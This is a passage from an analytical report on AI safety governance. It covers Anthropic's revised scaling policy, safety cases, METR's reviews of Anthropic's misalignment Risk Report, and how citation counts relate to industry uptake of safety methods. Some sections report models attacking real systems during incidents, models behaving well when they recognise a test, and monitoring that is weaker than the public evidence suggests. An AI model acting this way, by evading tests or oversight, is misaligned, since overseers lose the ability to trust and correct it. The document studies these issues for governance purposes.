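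### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic earned the leading score for a policy that it replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The company had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, but version 3.0 dropped that language.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. First, if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive mattered in the judgement about Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had to interpret subjective evidence and would also bear the cost of finding that the model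 had crossed a threshold.

The old promise always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above an acceptable level | Implied promise to pause | No promise to pause; Anthropic explains its decision in a Risk Report |
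| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Commitment for more capable models | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research | Affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Work towards roadmap goals once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | Description of the model's abilities and Anthropic's monitoring |
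| Safeguards for future models | Specified two levels ahead | Specified one level ahead |

Within weeks, Version 3.1 clarified that the new threshold for AI research refers to the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but they still had to wait for the same experiments, that pace might rise by much less.

#### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal models that could add significant risk, estimates the overall risk, and explains why the company went ahead with them. Another new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable" but does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

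Some of the goals are easier to meet than others. By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required only that it start them. Another goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme (outsiders paid to find them) combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. This comparison is a much more informative test, though Anthropic again judged the result itself.

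#### Criticism and defence

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger because it is costly. A Risk Report in which a company finds the risk unacceptable but still justifies a release would not cause the same alarm. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

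They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred a company that is open about its constraints to one that makes promises it won't keep.

The argument for honesty is good, but the change also made Anthropic harder to hold to account, because few outsiders can check an estimate of risk the way they could check whether the company had paused. Anthropic partly addressed this in April with version 3.2. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review when the August report came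 out.

Williams and Freund also thought that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in companies, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Events have also complicated the view that Anthropic would never pause. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after their models misbehaved during the summer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Earlier that month, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk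 inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company had activated part of its safety framework.

It isn't clear whether a capability threshold caused the pause. Training slowed after incidents, and Anthropic had kept the freedom to pause and resume whenever it saw fit. A framework on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

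### Borrowing the safety case

Even when a model has clearly crossed a threshold, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues separately proposed that AI laboratories do this with safety cases, citing their use in industries such as nuclear power. Researchers usually describe three kinds of argument for a frontier model:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause the harm.
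- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a control argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report* drew on both the template and the sketch.

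#### The critique from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. They work at the University of York, so they have a stake in how people use safety cases, but they also know the method well.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to deploy a finished model. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case early in the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record what risk remains and who accepted it. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

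They also found problems in the arguments themselves. AISI's cyber template links evidence to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with no argument in between. Under Kelly's method, an engineer would break such a broad claim into narrower ones before citing evidence.

Clymer and colleagues also limited their safety cases to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm. A hazard log would list the problem before then, when it might be easier to fix.

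Researchers who argue for starting safety work early sketched a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps with weapons. For each danger, they list measures during development, at release and afterwards. In a separate example, they assume that developers can't completely remove dangerous knowledge from training data, then discuss RLHF and deliberative alignment. The results of *Deep Ignorance* suggest that data filtering deserves a bigger place in that example, which supports their argument for starting early.

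Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. Engineers often measure risk as probability multiplied by severity, so if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability could give an enormous result. They turn to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm has no limit, hardly any precaution would cost too much, so somebody would still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

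#### Replies and a different objection

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's group, and later Hilton and colleagues, briefly discussed earlier stages. There is also good reason to rely more on testing for AI models than for engines. An engine's designers know what each part is for, but a laboratory often can't predict what a model will be able to do, as Anthropic found with its safety margin. This justifies more testing after training, but laboratories still need to examine the choices made before training.

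According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the complaint about evidence, but the complaint about reasoning resembles Leveson's argument about confirmation bias. A more complete safety case would not necessarily fix that bias, because a company could collect evidence for years and still look mainly for the kind that supports a release.

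A more basic problem, Cotra argues, is that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, so auditors have little to check.

### Testing Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's reports on misalignment are the public documents closest to a safety case for a frontier model. Anthropic wrote the first one as practice for its policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible".

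Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and deals with misalignment, automated research and weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in which its models attacked real systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The argument about misalignment has eight main claims, which in plainer words are:

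| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some situations is low |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
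| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the important ways things could go wrong |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

This partly does what Feakins and colleagues wanted. The support for claim 3, for example, covers both how Anthropic trained these particular models and how they behaved in tests. Claim 7 is as hard to support as the claim that the imaginary truck's hazard log was complete.

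The strength of Claim 3 can also depend heavily on an unstated assumption, that the four lines of evidence Anthropic gives for it are independent. Each line shows at most that the misalignment is "unlikely". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound. If the four are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If they share a weakness, such as models behaving well when they recognise a test, and so count as only one line of evidence, it falls only to about 4%. Anthropic lists that weakness among the report's limitations.

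#### METR's reviews

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

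The argument therefore did not establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may be true. Of the three kinds of argument, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted a version of inability and found control and alignment much less persuasive. An inability argument weakens as models become more capable, so a laboratory that depends on it needs its control and alignment arguments to improve quickly.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the automated research section of the February report, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had also given weight to several weeks of use without serious incidents. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use,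 but people also inferred from the Nimrod's service record that the aircraft was safe.

By November, the margin for automated research looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

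METR has the expertise a good reviewer needs but no power to delay a release. It finished the October review more than three months after the period the report covers. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but it discloses there that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors advance faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

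Other laboratories have begun to accept similar scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot assessment reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Capability thresholds are at level 4 among the leading laboratories, and judging by Anthropic's own account, they reached level 5 when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The frameworks that contain the thresholds have reached level 3 in California and the EU, although the companies still choose most of the thresholds. Safety cases for frontier models are at level 2 because expert reports and company frameworks name them. Anthropic regularly writes something close to a safety case, but no law seems to require one by that name, and no safety case is publicly known to have stopped or changed a release.

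## Academic attention compared with uptake

AI laboratories wrote the first policies on capability thresholds, and they write much of the most-cited research on AI safety. In the nine cases, sorting papers by citation count would often misidentify the research that engineers use.

### Who gets cited in AI safety

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided each paper and its citations among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half of both.

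| Institution | Papers on generative AI | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies, including Meta and Microsoft | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Stanford University | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

These totals cover all generative AI research. According to Strauss and colleagues, the companies dominate even more in safety research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. Most of the companies' lead comes from papers on alignment and testing.

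Totals like these can depend on a single paper. The database had no citation count for OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Strauss and colleagues put the count at 13,000 citations, more than MIT's total for all its generative AI papers. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters, so the table understates the companies' lead.

A 2026 analysis of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025 is consistent with this. Frontier laboratories were among the author organisations for 36.3% of the 465 contributions with known affiliations, and for 52.0% of the 98 of these that were highly cited. Highly cited contributions were those in the top quarter by citations per year, which meant at least 45.8 a year, based on counts from 18 August 2026. By these figures, about 30% of the laboratories' contributions were highly cited, compared with 16% of the rest.

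A language model assigned the affiliation labels in that analysis. A person checked its labels for only ten contributions, on the harder question of how much each result depended on having a frontier model, and agreed with five. The affiliation labels are probably more reliable, because affiliations are easier to read off a paper. Another 112 contributions had no citation count, which may hide the influence of research that laboratories publish on their own blogs.

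The 521 contributions came from three annual reviews of the field. The latest, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), deliberately leaves out standards, legislation and much work close to products. The sample therefore shows who gets cited within the research field, but not whose work reaches engineers.

### Whether company-funded research forms a closed circle

Citations would be an even worse guide if companies mainly cited each other. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) tested this in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, using 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The papers cover AI in general, and Gnewuch and Ruas identified their funding from the acknowledgements.

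For 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are not comparable because the citation threshold differed by group. It was 570 citations for industry-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for unfunded papers. Each threshold is the group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each, and each percentage is that index divided by the group's number of papers.

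The medians are a fairer comparison. Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, papers with other funding had 44 and unfunded papers had 10. Industry funding does seem to go with more citations, but only weakly. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, which would explain about 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas give.

The paper's evidence that industry-funded research is more insular is weaker. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers only 2% more than the average across funding types. The tendency to cite papers of the same type was stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none, which contradicts that claim. Acknowledgements also leave out a good deal of funding. A company's own researchers may not thank their employer for funding, in which case their papers would count as unfunded.

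### Topics that companies study little

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a product:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
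| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Model documentation, audits and evaluation standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but the ratio was about six to one on medicine and nearly seven to one on misinformation. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues also count false statements among the neglected topics. Companies published few papers on false statements, but almost as many as universities did, which is a larger share than they had overall.

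Together these topics account for 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers. Most of those papers have nothing to do with safety, so the topics make up a larger share of the companies' safety research. The 4% may also be an undercount, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems around a model that block harmful requests and answers. This count is one of the smallest, but it is the most relevant to uptake because companies were building these safeguards when researchers had barely written about them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers two months after the database stops in March 2025.

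### Which papers standards cite

Standards committees cite little research. The ISO standards published by the end of 2017 contained roughly a quarter of a million references, about three-quarters of them to other ISO standards. Only about one standard in four cited any scientific paper. Standards on medical equipment cited about a thousand papers in total, as did those on nanotechnology, while those on road vehicles cited very few. If a car standard doesn't cite a paper, that is therefore only weak evidence that the committee ignored it.

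ISO has no formal procedure for searching the literature, so the papers a standard cites depend a good deal on who takes part in writing it. Among 27 researchers in Germany whose papers ISO standards had cited, more than nine in ten had taken part in standards work themselves or had a co-author who did. Some had joined a committee by chance. Tim Kelly, who sat on the British committee for ISO 26262, thus took a fairly typical route. Committees also try to keep their reference lists short, because a longer standard costs more to produce.

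A researcher's employer also affects whether standards cite their work. Universities write most of Germany's scientific papers but wrote less than half of the German papers cited in ISO standards. Government research institutes wrote about 20% of the cited papers, despite producing a negligible share of the country's total. Standards work is often part of the job at these institutes, whereas a university researcher usually gains more from publishing another paper.

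Citation counts have some value in predicting which papers standards will cite. Neuhäusler and Blind (2026), in *The impact of ISO standards on the diffusion of scientific knowledge*, compared 6,754 papers cited in ISO standards with a control group ten times as large. They tracked each paper's citations before and after a standard cited it to separate two reasons why papers in standards have higher counts. The larger effect was that committees tended to pick papers that other researchers already cited heavily. Citations also rose after the standard came out, mostly for papers that had received little attention before. Raven and Blind (2017), in *The characteristics and impacts of scientific publications in biotechnology research*, had found a similar pattern in biotechnology, where papers in standards attracted more follow-up research for longer.

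This is the best evidence that citations and uptake go together, but it concerns only a weak form of uptake. ISO lists scientific papers in a bibliography that imposes no requirements, and a committee may cite a paper for a measurement or a definition without recommending its method.

Research and standards can also differ in what they cover. Ullrich and colleagues judged that car standards lag behind general AI standards, which are themselves unfinished, in accounting for how much an AI system's behaviour depends on its data and in covering its whole life. But they found that safety research mostly covers simple AI systems, while newer driving software combines several complex networks. Developers often train an existing network further for their own task, which invalidates earlier proofs about it. A committee that adopted the existing research would therefore still lack methods for many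 current systems. Ullrich and colleagues chose their references partly from experience, so this is an informed judgement rather than a count.

### The nine cases

The table below compares citations with uptake for the nine cases. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2003) introduced the model behind STPA, so it serves as that method's founding paper. Lags are differences between calendar years, and "or earlier" means that an older document could show an earlier date. A dash means the work has no dated citation figure.

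| Case and founding work | Citation evidence | First standard, guidance or law | First documented production use | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases: Kelly, 1998 | – | 1992 or earlier, British offshore rules (at least 6 years before) | Before 1992, nuclear plants (more than 6 years before) | 4 |
| STPA: Leveson, 2003 | – | 2022 or earlier, SAE J3187 (at most 19 years) | 2024 or earlier, Google (at most 21 years) | 5 |
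| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS): Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017 | – | 2019, Chinese industry standard (2 years) | No dated use beyond test vehicles | 2, probably 4 at Mobileye |
| Neural-network verification: Katz and colleagues, 2017 | 1,327 in the Scopus database, April 2026 | 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (6 years) | None known | 2 |
| Adversarial training: Madry and colleagues, 2017 | Ranked 2nd at its conference, March 2026 | 2024 or earlier, NIST guidance (at most 7 years) | None known | 2 |
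| Training on human preferences: Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ranked 15th at its conference, March 2026 | None known | 2022, InstructGPT as default (5 years) | 5 |
| Sparse autoencoders: Anthropic, 2023 | – | None known | None; a pre-release assessment in 2025 | 1 |
| Data filtering: O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | – | None known | 2024, GPT-4o (1 year before) | 5 |
| Capability thresholds: Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | – | 2026 or earlier, California's SB 53 (at most 3 years) | 2023, Anthropic (same year) | 5 |

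Some rows combine methods that reached different levels. Probes, the other half of the interpretability case, reached level 4 at Google DeepMind, and classifiers that screen chatbots reached level 5 at Anthropic. The evidence for the level 5 entries comes mainly from the companies themselves.

In three of the nine cases, engineers were using the method before its founding work came out or in the same year. For safety cases and data filtering, the research refined or tested existing practice. A lag from paper to practice is meaningful only if the idea started with the paper, which was not true in these cases.

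RSS had the shortest positive lag to a standard, yet there is little evidence that anyone outside Mobileye uses it for driving. The quick standard may reflect the inventors' effort on committees more than demand from engineers. Verification and adversarial training have gone nine years without a documented production use. Any average lag would have to exclude them, so it would make adoption look faster than it is.

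The lags also depend on which work counts as the founding one. If the history of training on human preferences began with the InstructGPT paper, the five-year lag to production would disappear. If the history of data filtering began with older work on removing toxic text, filtering would no longer appear to come before the research.

#### Whether the rankings match

Based on the available figures, citation rank does not seem to closely track uptake rank in these nine cases. A proper rank correlation would need citation counts for all nine from the same database on the same day, and even then the sample would be small enough to give only a rough answer.

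The paper by Katz and colleagues has 1,327 citations, or about 150 a year, more than three times the threshold for the top quarter of contributions in the 2026 analysis. But no aircraft is known to carry a network verified with its method. Paper Digest, a service that tracks research literature, ranked the adversarial-training paper second in influence among papers from its 2018 conference, and the paper by Christiano and colleagues fifteenth among those from a different conference in 2017. The rankings aren't directly comparable, but both papers are clearly prominent, and only the method from Christiano and colleagues is in routine use.

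Other work is used more than its academic attention would suggest. Safety cases and capability thresholds are in routine use, but Kelly's account of safety cases was a doctoral thesis and Anthropic's policy on capability thresholds was a company document. Neither kind of publication usually collects the most citations.

### Why citations and uptake diverge

A paper that supplies a benchmark can collect citations for years without anyone using its method in a product. The ACAS Xu networks have brought Katz and colleagues citations in this way, and researchers who propose a new defence against adversarial examples usually compare it with adversarial training. These citations are a fair measure of how useful the work is to other researchers. Safety cases don't provide a similar benchmark. A safety case for one truck on one route depends on private evidence, so nobody else can rerun it and report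 a better score.

Practical documents can be traced to research only indirectly. An engineer who learns Goal Structuring Notation on a course and follows ISO 26262 will cite the standard, if they cite anything. The SAE task force on STPA used an existing standard as its template. Research can therefore pass through a course, a committee and a company manual without being cited at any step.

Companies that use a method have even less reason to cite it, since products don't usually come with reference lists. Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot appears to have credited outside research for its data filtering. The published record may also be shrinking. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the institutions in their sample published less between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

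When a method is both highly cited and widely used, the use may have led to the citations. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, anyone who wrote about how chatbots work had a reason to cite the InstructGPT paper, including people with no interest in alignment. Neuhäusler and Blind measured a small effect of this kind in standards, but the effect is probably much larger for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

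People promoting a method can further blur the difference between attention and uptake. Mobileye's fact sheet on RSS lists organisations that have "lent their support to the model", including both Baidu, which put RSS in its driving software, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had only cited RSS in a report.

A fairer test of whether citations predict adoption would count only the citations a paper received before any company used its method. The count for the preference-training paper would stop at the end of 2021, and the count for data filtering would be zero.

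## What predicts adoption

Citation counts are a poor guide to which methods engineers will use. A better starting point is the work of Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread among groups such as farmers and doctors. Iowa farmers, for instance, took more than ten years to switch to hybrid seed corn, and most of them planted it in only part of their fields at first. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, Rogers listed five attributes that help an innovation spread:

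- **Relative advantage:** it works better than what people use now.
- **Compatibility:** it suits their existing habits, values and needs.
- **Simplicity:** it is easy to understand and use.
- **Trialability:** people can try it on a small scale first, as the farmers did.
- **Visible results:** other people can see that it works.

According to a cancer-screening study, *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, these attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates. But the figures depend on how people perceive an innovation, and people who have already adopted it may remember its advantages more favorably.

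Safety methods tend to do badly on advantage and visible results. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, explains that innovations people adopt now to avoid something unwanted later spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives flood insurance and burglar alarms as examples. The reward may also never come, as *Healthy Food as a New Technology* points out. If a hazard analysis prevents a crash, no one sees the benefit. RLHF is unusual among safety methods because customers could see the benefit in the first answer they read.

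Software methods in general have also spread slowly. Redwine and Riddle, in *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), found that they typically took 15 to 20 years to get from the first idea to wide use. STPA fits this pattern, while RLHF spread much faster. Neural-network verification and adversarial training are somewhat older than the 2017 papers that made them well known, but neither is clearly late yet by this measure. The 15-to-20-year figure covers only methods that succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how many never do.

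### Seven predictors and nine cases

Companies use five of the nine methods in real products or services: safety cases, STPA, RLHF, data filtering and capability thresholds. They make little use of the other four, which are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) outside Mobileye, neural-network verification, adversarial training and sparse autoencoders. Each of seven plausible predictors of uptake fits some of the cases and fails in others:

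| Predictor | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the product | RLHF made GPT-3 follow instructions | Safety cases are routine, although passengers get no better service from them |
| Low safety tax | Data filtering took under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance* | Capability thresholds spread, although crossing one can trigger expensive safeguards |
| Fit with existing pipelines | Interpretability: probes reuse activations that the chatbot computes anyway | Adversarial training needs only a change to ordinary training, but few developers use it |
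| Authors inside the company or on the committee | AI laboratories wrote the capability thresholds they apply | RSS: Intel chaired the IEEE group, which still left the formula out of its requirements |
| Demand from regulators or after an accident | Safety cases spread to offshore platforms after Piper Alpha | RLHF spread without a regulator asking for it |
| Evidence at production scale | Interpretability: Google tested probes on Gemini before relying on them | OpenAI filtered training data before anyone published a large test of filtering |
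| Training and tools | York taught hundreds of engineers to write safety cases | Neural-network verification has many tools and no known use in production |

When a method improves the product, that is the most reliable sign that companies will adopt it. None of the four little-used methods improves the product much. RSS makes a car drive more cautiously, adversarial training causes extra mistakes, and the other two don't change the product. But safety cases, data filtering and capability thresholds don't improve the product either. Companies adopted them for other reasons, such as getting permission to sell or protecting their reputation. If "benefit" included these reasons, it would cover anything a company adopted.

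Cost may matter less to safety engineers than the idea of a safety tax suggests. For *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 people who work on safety in industries such as aerospace, cars and railways. Of the 93 who completed the questionnaire, 36% said that economic factors often strongly influenced how people handled hazards, and 48% said this happened rarely or occasionally. Respondents most often said that their field viewed safety as a necessity regardless of cost. This fits the long use of expensive safety cases. However, Gleirscher and Nyokabi recruited largely through online professional groups, and safety specialists may not see every decision that managers make about money.

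Regulators can create demand for a document without creating demand for research on how to write it. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) studied security assurance cases, which are like safety cases but argue that a product is acceptably secure against attack. It found 13 regulations, standards and guides that required or suggested such cases for cars, and 13 ways car companies could use them. Researchers had published many methods for writing the cases, but none properly addressed the industry's constraints, and the literature offered no way to check the quality of a finished case.

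Mohamad then developed a method called CASCADE around the car industry's security standard, and security experts at a large carmaker judged it suitable for their development process. That makes it more promising than a method nobody in industry has tried, but a favourable review is not the same as routine use. AMLAS, York's guidance on machine learning, is in a similar position.

Having authors inside the company helps mainly because they can persuade the people who decide, or decide for themselves. Rogers noted that American cities adopted fluoridated water faster when a mayor or city manager made the decision than when voters did. An AI laboratory can change how it trains its next model without asking anyone else, while the aviation committee on machine learning had to work through about 1,800 comments on one draft. Insiders can also reject a method quickly. Google DeepMind's researchers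 could have put sparse autoencoders into Gemini, but turned to probes after probes did better in their own test.

There is too little evidence at production scale to explain much of the uptake in vehicles and aircraft. Gleirscher and Nyokabi report that Martins and Gorschek's review of research on safety requirements found a lack of evidence that recent safety research is useful or usable. Practitioners mostly rely on other sources. Those in the survey rated expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and case reports highest, and management's recommendations lowest. A method may therefore spread more easily through a respected colleague than through a controlled experiment, which would help explain York's influence.

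#### Training and the barriers to formal methods

The survey provides some evidence that training predicts adoption. Respondents most often named inexperienced safety engineers and faulty hazard analyses as seriously harming safety work, and 93% agreed that they had to adapt their skills to new technologies.

Respondents were also fairly positive about formal methods. Among the 58 who rated the benefit to safety work, the typical rating was medium. Many others skipped the question or said they didn't know, so the result mostly reflects people who already had an opinion about formal methods. One respondent complained of "too much faith in testing" and a reluctance to use formal methods.

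Other studies suggest reasons for that reluctance. Graaf and colleagues, whom Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite, studied companies that build software into machines and devices. They identified three main obstacles to new methods: incompatibility with older systems, immaturity and added complexity. The first and third correspond to Rogers's compatibility and simplicity. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 130 specialists what limited industrial use, and the most common answer was that engineers lacked training. Specialists have an obvious reason to blame training rather than the methods.

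Airbus overcame the same obstacles once proofs could replace expensive tests, so the obstacles probably matter most when a company has little to gain. Google's experience with STPA also suggests this, since most engineers who attended its workshop never used the method on their own systems. Training seems to help people who already have a reason to use a method, but does much less to give others a reason.

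### Whether cheap techniques are the right ones

Tice and colleagues assume, without testing it, that developers are more likely to use a safety technique with a low safety tax. This is plausible, but if companies choose techniques mainly for their low safety tax, the ones that spread may not be the ones that address the worst risks.

Suppose an AI system is expected to cause $100 million of harm, of which its developer would bear only 5%. Technique A costs $0.2 million and prevents 5% of the harm. Technique B costs $4 million and prevents 60%.

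| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $0.2 million | $4 million |
| Harm prevented | $5 million | $60 million |
| Company's share of that saving | $0.25 million | $3 million |
| Company adopts it | Yes | No |

The company adopts A and rejects B, although B would do far more good and nobody in the example is careless or dishonest. Strauss and colleagues make a related claim that real companies increasingly base their research priorities on business incentives and less on a full assessment of the risks. RLHF and debate also fit the argument, since companies adopted RLHF, which improved answers people could already judge, but not debate, which is meant for answers they can't.

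But engineers can make good techniques cheaper. If they cut the cost of B to $2 million, the company would adopt it without any change in its motives. Anthropic did something like this when it cut the computing overhead of its classifiers. Tice and colleagues also found a version of their method that needs only about a tenth as many documents about well-behaved AI, adding them only in an extra 1% of training at the end. After later training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Its average score on ability tests was slightly higher (0.47 against 0.45). They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be chance, but the smaller version clearly kept most of the benefit.

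Despite its low cost, that method was not adopted after OpenAI's disappointing trial. Engineering can't remove every drawback of a safety measure. Moonshot could not remove all of its model's hacking ability without damaging its ordinary programming ability, and a pause in development is inherently expensive. In such cases, a law may work better than a cheaper technique. In the example, making the company liable for 10% of the harm would raise its share of B's saving to $6 million, enough to justify the original price.

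### A forecast from 2024

Predictors are more convincing when someone uses them before the outcome is known. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each area, they then asked whether further work would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful, and made tentative predictions:

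| Area | Share of papers | Forecast | Developments since |
|---|---|---|---|
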